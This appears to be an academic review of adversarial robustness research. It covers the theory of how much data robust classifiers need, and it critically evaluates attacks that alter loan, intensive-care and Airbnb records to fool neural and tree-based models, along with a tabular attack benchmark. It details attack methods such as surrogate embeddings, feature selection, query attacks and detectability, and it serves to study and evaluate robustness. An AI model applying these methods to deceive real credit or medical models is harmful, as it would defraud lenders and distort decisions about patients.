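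The attacker uses one fixed shift per class, regardless of the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also holds without an attacker if the class centres move by up to ε in each feature. A lender's model could face such a shift when used at a second lender whose borrowers differ slightly in every field.

The lower bound assumes that θ is random and that the learner knows nothing about it in advance. Prior knowledge about a dataset could reduce the number of examples needed, and real images may be less noisy than the data in the model.

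### Thresholding a binary vector

Suppose θ is (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) and the learner's only example is (1, −1, −1, 1, −1), with label +1. The example's third value has the wrong sign. The learner uses the example as its weights, so the third weight also has the wrong sign. A new input of class +1, (1, −1, 1, −1, −1), has a score of 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The score is positive, so the learner classifies the input correctly.

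With ε = 0.3, the attacker changes the input to (0.7, −0.7, 1.3, −1.3, −0.7). The score falls to −0.5, so the answer is wrong. Thresholding replaces every value of zero or more with 1 and every negative value with −1. As with rounding on binarised MNIST, this restores the original input, (1, −1, 1, −1, −1), and the score returns to 1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot push any value past zero, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

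A Gaussian input can have values close to zero, such as (0.2, −0.1, 1.4, −2.0, −0.6). Thresholding this input gives the same binary vector as before and a score of 1. The attack changes the input to (−0.1, 0.2, 1.7, −2.3, −0.3), which becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1) after thresholding and scores −3. Here thresholding makes the attack more effective because it turns two changes of 0.3 into changes of 2. The lower bound for Gaussian data applies to all classifiers, including those that threshold their input, so thresholding cannot close the gap.

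*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, reports less favourable results for binary data when an attacker can flip values. One of the surveyed papers studies rules that require several yes/no conditions to hold at once. For certain distributions, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with d, the number of values in each example, if the attacker can flip up to about log d values, and faster than any polynomial if the attacker can flip more.

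### Tests on real images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. For each subset size and attack strength, they reported the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it without an attack. SVHN is the clearest case because it has enough images for accuracy to level off, and ordinary accuracy did so well before robust accuracy.

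They then replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. The network needed far fewer images to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 it came close to the best published results with no other change to the architecture or training. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This matches the theory, although the two datasets also differ in many other ways. Ding and colleagues' binarised MNIST provides a better-controlled comparison because the digits stay the same.

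More data does not always narrow the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, which also studies Gaussian and Bernoulli models, finds that extra data eventually closes the gap in one regime and keeps widening it in the other. The data distribution and the attacker's strength determine which regime applies.

### From no extra cost to an exponential one

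The gap can be much larger than √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which the gap grows exponentially with the number of features. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, their construction needs only 23 features, and many tables have at least that many. Each of the first 22 is randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last feature is the label scaled down to a tiny value.

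An ordinary classifier uses the last feature and is always right. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the function that determines the label from the other features. But 22 binary features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible functions, any learner's robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. Real tabular data is unlikely to be this difficult, since the chance of default does not vary arbitrarily between similar applicants.

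On real data, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Extra computation helped much less.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robustness requires no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. This seems to contradict the results above. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) independently reached the same bound for problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists. The bound depends on the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

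The results are compatible because Hanneke and Shaeiri compare worst cases over all distributions. The VC dimension of linear classifiers on d features is d + 1, so in the worst case both ordinary and robust learning need a number of examples proportional to d. The Gaussian clouds need far fewer examples than the worst-case guarantee requires, with one enough for ordinary accuracy and about √d for robustness. In the problem with 23 features, the family of all functions of 22 binary values has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million, so a training set of 50,000 is far too small for the guarantee to help.

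Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains many robust classifiers, each on a random selection of about half the examples, and combines their predictions by vote. The proof assumes that each classifier makes as few robust errors as possible on its selection, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such voting would make real networks more robust.

### Classes with a gap between them

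The Gaussian clouds overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, by Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), covers classes that do not overlap. They call data linearly r-separable if some linear classifier classifies every input correctly, even after any change to the input of size up to r.

The margin is the distance from the best boundary to the nearest input. When a distribution's diameter is at most a fixed multiple of the margin, the standard maximum-margin method, which places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, has an expected ordinary error of at most order 1/n after n examples, regardless of dimension. But for any learning algorithm and any n, the expected robust error is at least c·d/n for some distribution in this family, where d is the number of features and c is a constant. Reaching a given robust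 error can therefore take ten times as many examples when there are ten times as many features.

The difference comes from how precisely the learner has to place the boundary. For ordinary accuracy, any boundary that separates the classes is enough. But if the gap between the classes is barely wide enough to allow robustness against an attacker with budget r, tilting the boundary slightly brings some inputs within the attacker's reach. To avoid this, the learner needs enough examples close to the margin, and the number required grows with the dimension.

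If the data are instead separable at r + γ, the boundary can be slightly off without harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust error at radius r is at most of order

Δ² / (γ²·n)

where Δ is the diameter of the space that contains the data. The number of features does not appear in this bound, but the extra separation matters a great deal. If Δ is 10, the bound is proportional to 100/n for γ = 1 and to 10,000/n for γ = 0.1. The diameter can also grow with the number of features. With d features scaled from 0 to 1, two records can be as far apart as √d in ℓ2 distance.

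Digits are plausibly separable, since a 3 rarely looks exactly like an 8. Loan data may not be, because identical files can have different outcomes. In that case, neither the lower bound nor the guarantee applies.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label but that small changes to the input can reverse. The paper defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. The patterns that make networks vulnerable are features that are useful but not robustly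 useful.

In their main experiment, they chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

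| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the small alterations must contain information that also holds for ordinary photographs. The last row is the most convincing because every dog in that version has the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise a dog's visible shape would get every dog in the test set wrong. In the version with random targets, some robust features might become slightly correlated with the new labels, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which the paper cites, found that this could explain only a little of the accuracy.

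A serious objection is that adversarial examples can also exist without predictive but fragile features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary images, so removing every fragile feature from a dataset might still leave a model vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and reply that these features are enough to keep a model vulnerable unless training discourages their use. Their experiment supports this narrower claim but does not show what share of adversarial examples comes from the data.

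Prach and Lampert criticise the definition of a feature as too general to reveal much about a dataset, since any function qualifies. They looked for directions in which CIFAR-10 images barely vary. After they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variation contain about 72% of the variance, yet a network trained on them reached only about 43%. This is good evidence that the data contain fragile information, and it does not depend on the disputed definition.

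Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation that places the cause in the network. They propose that vulnerability may come mainly from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In a standard image network, they confirmed only that adversarial training changes superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer to represent. On synthetic data where the fragile features were known, the network dropped exactly those.

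In a table, whether a column is fragile depends partly on the maximum that the analyst divides it by.

### Sample number, dimension, density and separation

The papers in the survey by Xiong and colleagues mostly agree on whether each property of the data helps or hurts robustness. Robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, and in many settings the number needed rises with the dimension. Some of the extra examples can be unlabelled or generated. Higher dimension also makes attacks easier and several defences less effective. Higher density, meaning that the examples of a class lie closer together, helps because a model cannot place its boundary accurately where examples are sparse. Greater separation between classes helps because the attacker has to make larger changes.

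These properties are hard to change one at a time. For example, removing columns from a table lowers the dimension but may also remove the differences that separate the classes. Dimension alone can also predict robustness poorly. In one surveyed paper, MNIST images enlarged to the dimension of CIFAR-10 were still easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images, and the density of the classes predicted robustness better than dimension did.

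The argument from concentration of measure applies only to classes that are spread smoothly through the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) points out that confining classes to small regions does not guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and that checking this separation is generally intractable for real images.

Robustness may depend more on the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class than on the number of pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated this dimension for a range of CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and found that it was lower for the more robust models. Even for the most robust ones, two estimation methods gave about 250 and 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images. This is a correlation across existing models, so it does not show that reducing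 the dimension would make a model robust.

Most of the papers that Xiong and colleagues reviewed used only images, and the little evidence from tables is less encouraging. *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Statistical Effect Size on Model Performance* (2025) tested on two mixed tables, Adult and Bank, whether class separation predicts how many records are enough. Across four types of model, neither of its two measures of separation meaningfully predicted when more records stopped helping. However, it measured only ordinary accuracy.

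*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* measured robustness on Adult and a bank marketing table and found opposite rankings on the two, but did not relate the difference to any property of the data. It also calculated accuracy only on records that satisfied the attack's constraints, so the figures may cover different shares of each table. Testing Schmidt and colleagues' theory on tables would require training on increasing numbers of records and measuring robust accuracy at each size, which neither study did.

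## Loans, intensive care and Airbnb: an attack on mixed features

In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Levy, Mathov and colleagues (2020) argue that models trained on heterogeneous tables are as susceptible to adversarial examples as models trained on images. They attacked models that predict loan defaults, deaths in intensive care and the prices of Airbnb listings. The attacks on their own neural networks succeeded for at least 94% of the records they tried. If the claim holds for heterogeneous data in general, a lender could infer that its models are vulnerable without attacking them.

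When Levy and colleagues wrote their paper, few researchers had attacked models that use tables with mixed feature types. They attribute this to the complexity of such data and to the field's turn towards neural networks and images, not to any strength in the models. In their view, existing attacks could not handle mixed features or the rules that valid records must follow. A 2018 attack on a credit-score classifier changed only continuous features. A 2019 attack by Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories and measured changes by ℓ2 distance, so the columns with the largest values dominated the measurement.

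The closest earlier methods came from research on counterfactual explanations, which list the changes that would get a rejected applicant a loan. Some of these methods kept immutable features fixed and favoured realistic combinations of values, but they were designed to help applicants rather than deceive a model.

### A definition of validity

Levy and colleagues call an adversarial example x* valid if

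P(X = x* | y) > κ  and  x*ᵢ = xᵢ for every immutable feature i

Here X is a random record from the data distribution, y is the correct label of the original record x, and κ is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. An altered loan application is therefore valid if it is likely enough among the applications of people who default and its credit bureau score and other immutable fields are unchanged.

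If someone can estimate the probabilities, the probability condition replaces many separate rules that would otherwise have to be written down. A record with 2.5 children has a probability of zero because nobody has 2.5 children. Levy and colleagues also give the example of a year of birth after the year of death. Each year may be common in the data, but the combination never occurs. A loan application with a reduced amount and the old instalment has the same defect.

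That proviso is hard to meet because the probability of any exact record shrinks with each added field, so a threshold that suits one table is useless on another. The loan table has 21 categorical features. If each were an independent yes/no field, equally likely to go either way, every possible record would have a probability of about one in two million. Under the same assumptions, the figure for the Airbnb table, which has 133 categorical features, would be about 10⁻⁴⁰. Continuous features have a probability density instead, which depends on the units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the density by 1,000. A threshold can also exclude genuine applicants with unusual circumstances.

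The choice of which class the altered record has to resemble also matters, because a record can pass the test for either class and fail the test for the other. Levy and colleagues compare it with the original class, so a defaulter's altered application must still look like a defaulter's. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024), Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues instead compare it with the class the model now assigns, because a slightly altered application can look normal among defaulters but odd among the reliable borrowers it is now classed with.

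### From mixed columns to a continuous space

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which Levy and colleagues call "arbitrary at best" for categorical features. Suppose a lender codes housing as 0 for "rents", 1 for "owns" and 2 for "has a mortgage", and the gradient for a renter is positive, so a higher number raises the loss. An attacker following the gradient would change "rents" to "owns". If the lender had swapped the codes for "owns" and "has a mortgage", a positive gradient would have led the attacker to choose "has a mortgage" instead.

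Their remedy is an embedding, a function f that turns each record into a short list of continuous numbers. They train a neural network to compute f so that records with the same outcome end up close together and records with different outcomes end up far apart. Distance in the new space therefore reflects similarity in outcome, while the original distance from "rents" to "owns" has no such meaning. If renters and mortgage holders with similar finances default about equally often, the network can place them near each other, whatever codes the lender gave them. The embedding reduces the 52 features of a loan record to four numbers, the 126 features of a patient record to 20, and the 157 features of an Airbnb listing to 15.

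A single further layer, C, then predicts the outcome from the embedding. The two parts together form the surrogate model C(f(x)), which has usable gradients even if the real target is a tree ensemble. The attacker looks for the valid record x* that minimises

L_adv(C(f(x*)), y) + ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂

The term L_adv falls as the surrogate's prediction moves away from the correct label. The distance term keeps the altered record close to the original in the embedding, and Levy and colleagues expect this closeness to keep the record realistic.

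This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they adapted an image attack that changes one feature after another. The attack picks the mutable feature with the largest gradient, calculates how far to move it, and replaces the result with the nearest permitted value, such as a whole number or an existing category. If the surrogate still classifies the input correctly, the attack adds another feature and tries again. On the invented loan classifier, it would start with the loan amount, which has the largest weight, and could succeed without changing any other feature.

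The embedding may not do everything Levy and colleagues want from it. They train it to separate outcomes, not possible records from impossible ones, so an application with the wrong instalment may be embedded very close to the consistent version. The categories also still enter the network as consecutive integers, and the attack chooses features by the gradient with respect to those integers, so the order of the codes can influence the choice. Levy and colleagues did not run the attack without the embedding, so its contribution is unknown.

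### Results on the neural networks

The loan data come from Home Credit, a consumer lender, and the model predicts whether a customer will repay. The intensive care model predicts whether a patient will die. The Airbnb model predicts the logarithm of a listing's price, and an attack counts as successful if the prediction is off by more than 0.75. With natural logarithms, that means a predicted price more than double the correct one or less than half of it. Levy and colleagues attacked 500 records from each dataset.

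| Dataset | Records | Features | Immutable | Categorical | Success on the surrogate | Features changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 300,000 | 52 | 22 | 21 | 98.2% | 2.27 |
| Intensive care | 91,000 | 126 | 81 | 21 | 94.4% | 3.51 |
| Airbnb | 57,000 | 157 | 48 | 133 | 99.8% | 5.28 |

Most successful attacks changed only one or two features, but a minority with many changes raised the averages. Categorical features accounted for about 70% of the changes on the loan data, 82% on Airbnb and just over half in intensive care. The Airbnb figure is about what you'd expect, because 85% of that table's features are categorical. But only 17% of the intensive care features are categorical, so the attack changed them far more often than their number would suggest. An attack that skipped unordered categories, as Ballet and colleagues' did, could miss much of this weakness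 to categorical changes.

The success rates are less informative than they look because the budget allowed the attack to change every mutable feature: 30 for loans, 45 for intensive care and 109 for Airbnb. Suppose two loan applicants have the same credit bureau score and match in every other immutable field, but the model approves only one. Copying all the mutable fields from the approved application to the rejected one is bound to succeed. The equivalent for images would be to let the attacker replace every pixel, which can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The number of features changed is therefore better evidence of fragility than the 98% success rate.

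Levy and colleagues chose the ℓ0 distance, which counts altered fields, because each alteration takes a real applicant some effort and because the scales of the columns differ too much for other distances. But ℓ0 puts no limit on how far a field can move. Dividing the total change they report in numeric features by the number of those features changed gives an average of about 10 units on the loan data, 3 on the intensive care data and 4.5 on the Airbnb data. Before the attack, they had rescaled every column either to run from 0 to 1 or to have a standard deviation of 1. Changes this large are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the units are presumably standard deviations. If incomes had a standard deviation of $30,000, an increase of ten standard deviations would add $300,000 to an applicant's income.

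Such changes may alter the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues make this point about an applicant who loses a job, and it applies especially to the Airbnb listings, where most categorical features record whether the property has some amenity. A listing that gains or loses five amenities may deserve a different price. Nobody can look up the right price for an altered listing, so the 99.8% includes both errors and justified changes in the predicted price, in unknown proportions.

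### Transfer to the tree models

Levy and colleagues expect the real target to be a tree-based model, so they tried the adversarial examples from the surrogate on a single decision tree, a random forest and LightGBM, which builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table also gives the share of examples that fooled each of these models. The figures in brackets are for an adjusted attack, which selects the features that are most important in the target model instead of those with the largest gradient in the surrogate.

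| Dataset | LightGBM | Random forest | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 38% (44%) | 36% (42%) | 38% (48%) |
| Intensive care | 27% (36%) | 20% (36%) | 24% (61%) |
| Airbnb | 14% (30%) | 19% (33%) | 21% (32%) |

On every dataset, most of the unadjusted attack's examples failed against every tree model, though Levy and colleagues describe its success rates as "already high". On Airbnb, where the surrogate was easiest to fool, only about one in seven examples fooled LightGBM. An evaluator would have ranked the Airbnb data as the least safe of the three after testing only the neural network, but as the safest after testing the tree models. The adjusted attack does better in every case, but it also requires the attacker to know which features the target relies on. Levy and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker already has the target's training data.

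Some of the transfers may not be due to the attack. A tree model that misclassifies a record before it is altered will often misclassify the altered version too, and Levy and colleagues don't describe removing such records. Mistakes on unaltered records are common in the loan data. Given one customer who defaults and one who repays, LightGBM rates the defaulter as riskier only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When Itzhakev and colleagues attacked models trained on the same hospital data, they first discarded every record that either the target or the surrogate got wrong, which left only 69% of the test records.

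A low transfer rate does not show that the trees are robust, either. Itzhakev and colleagues compared transferred examples with query attacks, in which the attacker submits altered records to the target model and uses its outputs to improve them. They attacked four tree ensembles, using the hospital records, Twitter accounts labelled as hateful or not, and a telecom company's records of video quality.

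| Dataset | Mutable features | Success on the surrogate | Share of these that also fool the trees | Success of query attacks on the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 109 of 115 | 99% | 3–87% | 100% |
| Intensive care | 45 of 74 | 87–89% | 9–55% | 98–100% |
| Video quality | 9 of 23 | 68% | 73–75% | 50–83% |

On the hospital data, a query attack would have caused the target model to misclassify nearly every record that the transferred examples did not. The low transfer rates there therefore reflect a poor match between surrogate and target much more than any robustness in the tree models. This is good evidence for the weaker half of Levy and colleagues' argument, that models for mixed data are vulnerable, and it comes from tree models, which are the usual choice for such data.

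A real attacker may not be able to send as many queries as the query attacks needed. The boundary attack needed about 900 to 3,500 queries per patient record, depending on the model, and HopSkipJump needed around 120,000. A lender would notice 900 versions of the same application, whereas a transferred example takes a single attempt. The query attacks also changed more features on most models for the Twitter and hospital data. On the Twitter data, they changed about 103 of the 115 features, compared with about seven for the transferred examples.

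The choice of features explains much of the variation in transfer. On the hospital data, 9–25% of the examples transferred when the attack picked features at random, compared with 18–55% when it picked the features that mattered most to a tree ensemble the attacker had trained separately. An attacker who has never seen the target but has similar data can therefore get part of the gain from Levy and colleagues' adjustment.

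On the video data, transferred examples did better than they had against most models for the other two datasets, and query attacks did worse, so the two approaches had similar overall success against several models. Someone who tested only the video data could have concluded that an evaluator can use either attack, which would be badly wrong for the hospital data.

In both studies, attacks on the surrogate succeeded more often where a larger share of the features was mutable. The order is Airbnb, loans, intensive care in the original study, and Twitter, intensive care, video in the follow-up. With only three datasets in each study, this could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with immutable features hindering the attacker.

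Attack results differ even between two studies of the same hospital data. Levy and colleagues kept 126 features and Itzhakev and colleagues kept 74, of which 45 were mutable in each case. The attack's success rate on the surrogate model was 94% in the original study and 87–89% in the follow-up. The studies also used different networks and selected records differently, so the dropped features may not explain the gap. Still, two groups that both report testing on "the intensive care data" may have tested different things.

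### Valid one field at a time

Validity is defined for the whole record, but after each step the attack checks only that each feature's value could occur on its own. Levy and colleagues state that this does not ensure that the values could occur together. Their own example of an invalid record, in which the year of birth is later than the year of death, would pass as long as both years appear somewhere in the data. The loan application with the reduced amount and the old instalment would also pass. The distance term in the embedding may discourage such combinations, but nothing rules them out.

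Levy and colleagues did not count how many of their successful examples break a rule that links fields, and they leave preserving such relations, and measuring how well an attack does so, to future work. Some of the successes may therefore be records that a lender or hospital would reject at once. Their data preparation also hides part of the problem. Wherever a group of columns had correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95, they kept one at random and dropped the rest. If the instalment column is dropped, a wrong instalment cannot affect the model's output, even though a real applicant still has to fill in that field.

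According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), the method respects immutable features, data types, ranges and distributions, but not relations between features. Only attacks of a different design enforce those relations.

Itzhakev and colleagues partly closed this gap. In the hospital data, they identified four features that depend on others in ways the table does not fully reveal, including two components of a clinical severity score. They trained a regression model to predict each of the four from the rest of the record, and after every change the attack replaced the four values with the predictions. This keeps a diagnosis code roughly consistent with the patient's other measurements. The method does not work when features depend on each other in a circle, and it requires knowing beforehand which features are dependent.

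They then measured how odd the altered records looked. An isolation forest, a method that flags records easy to separate from the rest, caught 95–97% of the boundary attack's successes on the hospital data. It caught only 20–30% of HopSkipJump's, and fewer than 30% of the transferred examples when the attack had chosen features by importance. The false alarm rate on unaltered patients was 3–4%. HopSkipJump had fooled the tree ensembles on about 98% or more of the records, so most of the records it altered both fooled the model and went unflagged. These figures make it unlikely that the trees are vulnerable only to absurd inputs, although an unflagged record may still break a medical rule.

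### As susceptible as images?

Levy and colleagues show that neural networks trained on three unrelated tables with mixed features can be fooled by changes to a few mutable fields, each permissible by itself. A minority of these changes also fool tree models. Mixed features and fixed fields therefore don't protect a model by themselves. The same attack method works across the tables, but the attacker must train a new embedding for each one.

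The comparison with images is a separate claim, which they did not test with any experiment on images. Success rates close to 100% could not settle it anyway. Undefended networks also fail almost completely on images when the attacker has a large enough budget, and two models that both fail almost always may still differ greatly in how large a change they can withstand. To compare them, an evaluator would have to shrink the budget until some attacks fail, and would need a distance that is comparable between images and loan records. The ℓ0 distance does not meet this requirement, because changing two of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image is a much smaller intervention than changing two of the 52 features in a loan record. Other distances designed for mixed data have their own difficulties.

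The journal version, *Not all datasets are born equal* (2022), repeats the claim that models trained on heterogeneous data are "as susceptible" as those trained on images, again based on three datasets from different domains. But its summary of the results is more cautious. The 2020 abstract ends by describing susceptibility as "unimpaired" by the constraints of heterogeneous data, while the 2022 abstract concludes only that the models are "still susceptible". Itzhakev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, note that it did not evaluate whether the altered records were coherent.

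Immutable features also allow a defence that is not available for digital images. Levy and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model on these features alone, and no attacker of the kind they consider could then affect its output. On the loan data, such a model would use 22 of the 52 features. They call this defence a naive baseline and did not measure how much accuracy the model would lose.

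## Eleven tables: measuring a small change in mixed features

To compare how easy two datasets are to attack, an evaluator has to allow changes of the same size on both. For photographs scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 at least refers to the same amount of brightness, but for tables its meaning depends on how someone scaled the columns, as the loan example showed. How the columns are prepared can even determine which of two altered records counts as closer to the original.

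### Which record is closer?

A 40-year-old customer has an income of $30,000, in a table where incomes run from $0 to $100,000 and ages from 20 to 70. If the analyst divides each column by its range, raising the customer's income by $12,000 is a change of 0.12 and raising the age by four years is a change of 0.08. A budget of 0.1 permits only the change in age. If a customer with an income of $200,000 joins the table, the same rise in income becomes 0.06, which is smaller than the change in age, and the budget permits either change. Standard deviations are less affected by one customer than ranges are, but they also differ between datasets.

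The distance between two card types depends on how the analyst codes them. Integer coding gives each type a number, and one-hot coding gives each type its own column of zeros and ones, as with housing in the loan example.

| Coding of card type | Debit to credit | Debit to prepaid |
|---|---|---|
| Integers in the order debit, credit, prepaid, scaled to 0–1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integers in the order credit, debit, prepaid, scaled to 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
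| One-hot, ℓ∞ distance | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot, ℓ2 distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the original table, a $60,000 rise in income is a change of 0.6. Switching to a credit card is a smaller change than this under integer coding but a larger one under one-hot coding. With eleven card types coded as integers, neighbouring types are only 0.1 apart, so a budget of 0.1 allows a switch between them that one-hot coding would rule out.

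Researchers have not settled on one way to code mixed features. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists six attack studies: one dropped categorical features, one used integers, two used one-hot coding and two divided continuous features into discrete steps. The paper suggests trying Gower's distance, which divides each numeric difference by the column's range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over the features. That removes the effect of the coding, but the wealthy customer would still double the range of the income column and so halve the distance for income.

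### Five attacks on eleven datasets

The benchmark *TabAttackBench* measures how often attacks succeed and how noticeable their changes are. Three of its five attacks work within an ℓ∞ budget: FGSM, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues; BIM, which repeats it in smaller steps; and PGD, which here means BIM from a random starting point. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, look for the smallest ℓ2 change that changes the model's prediction. The targets are logistic regression, a small neural network, and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. All five attacks need gradients, so the benchmark has no tree ensembles.

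Adult, COMPAS and Electricity mix numbers and categories. The other eight datasets are numeric and cover subjects such as particle physics, breast cancer and wine. He and colleagues scale numeric columns to run from 0 to 1 and use one-hot coding for categories. For their main comparisons they set ε to 0.3, which would allow an attacker to add $30,000 to the income and 15 years to the age in the example above. In their example of a "minor yet realistic" change, a loan nearly doubles, from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, and its term becomes 31.3 months.

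The table averages their published success rates over the four models and the datasets in each group.

| Attack | Three mixed datasets | Eight numeric datasets | Mixed datasets without Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.9% | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| BIM | 87.8% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| PGD | 86.4% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| DeepFool | 89.8% | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.6% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Random noise | 34.8% | 35.9% | 41.6% |

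Every attack did worse on the mixed datasets than on the numeric ones, but this is weak evidence that categories protect a model, because without Adult, four of the five attacks did better on the mixed datasets. The choice of dataset within a group mattered much more than the group. DeepFool's average ℓ2 distance was 0.21 in both groups, but among the numeric datasets it ranged from 0.016 on Higgs, a physics dataset, to 0.45 on breast cancer.

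The success rates also include mistakes that the models make without any attack. On the software dataset jm1, logistic regression misclassifies 19.25% of unaltered records, and the Carlini–Wagner attack has the same 19.25% success rate, with an average change that rounds to zero. These mistakes also account for much of the apparent success of random noise, since the models misclassify about 25% of unaltered records on the mixed datasets and 21% on the numeric ones.

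Even the ranking of models reverses between datasets. Under FGSM, the small neural network had a lower attack success rate than FT-Transformer on Adult (30% against 90%) but a much higher one on breast cancer (99% against 35%). Some of FT-Transformer's apparent robustness may come from poorly tuned attacks. On breast cancer, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer fell from about 35% to almost zero as the budget grew, even though a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. He et al. traced such drops to BIM's step size, and smaller steps removed them.

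Results can also differ between studies that use the same dataset and the same ε. In the earlier study *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) also ran FGSM at ε = 0.3 against a neural network trained on Adult. The attack's success rate was 85%, compared with 30% in the benchmark. The two studies used different networks and kept different numbers of numeric features, and either difference could explain the gap.

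### Can the benchmark isolate the effect of categories?

The mixed and numeric datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of categorical features. One-hot coding turns Adult's 14 features into 105 columns and COMPAS's 16 into 58, while no numeric dataset has more than 50. The numeric datasets range from 569 records to a million, and the mixed ones from about 17,000 to 45,000. The benchmark uses only one coding, so it cannot show how much the coding contributes. Electricity has 14 columns, close to some numeric datasets, and nearly every attack on it succeeded. But only one of its features is categorical, so it is weak evidence about categories.

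The attacks also barely tested the categorical features. Against the neural networks, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool changed many of the numeric columns in the mixed datasets but almost none of the categorical ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change needed to switch categories, which involves flipping two one-hot columns. That could explain the DeepFool result, because DeepFool minimises distance. FGSM, however, is designed to change every column with a nonzero gradient by the full budget, whatever the total distance. Its failure to change the categorical columns suggests that they had no usable gradient.

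PGD changed about half of the categorical columns, which He and colleagues attribute to its projection step. Its random starting point is a more likely cause. BIM, which has no random start, did not change those columns, while random noise changed about half of all columns on Adult and COMPAS, where most columns are categorical.

A budget of 0.3 cannot turn a 0 into a 1. On Adult, FGSM changed about 45 columns of the average input to logistic regression, and the average ℓ2 distance of 1.96 is about what 45 changes of 0.3 would produce. Most of these columns must have been categorical, since Adult has only six numeric ones. The altered records therefore had fractional values in categorical columns, so the 99.97% success rate is weak evidence about applications that a person could submit.

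A better test would keep the records the same and vary one property at a time, as Ding and colleagues did with images. For example, an evaluator could train models on Adult with its categorical features one-hot coded, integer coded or removed, then repeat all three with fewer records.

### Four measures of a noticeable change

Imperceptibility, meaning how hard a change is to notice, is easier to judge in a photograph than in a table. The 2024 study proposed seven properties that an imperceptible change to a table should have. Three cover immutable features, feasible values and dependencies between features, and He and colleagues judged these only by looking at examples. The benchmark uses the other four, and each becomes hard to interpret when the dataset changes.

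| Measure | Calculation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | ℓ2 distance from the original record | Grows with the number of columns |
| Sparsity | Share of columns changed | Depends on the coding |
| Deviation | Share of altered records that are outliers | Normal rate of outliers differs between datasets |
| Sensitivity | Sum of each numeric change divided by the column's standard deviation | Leaves out categories |

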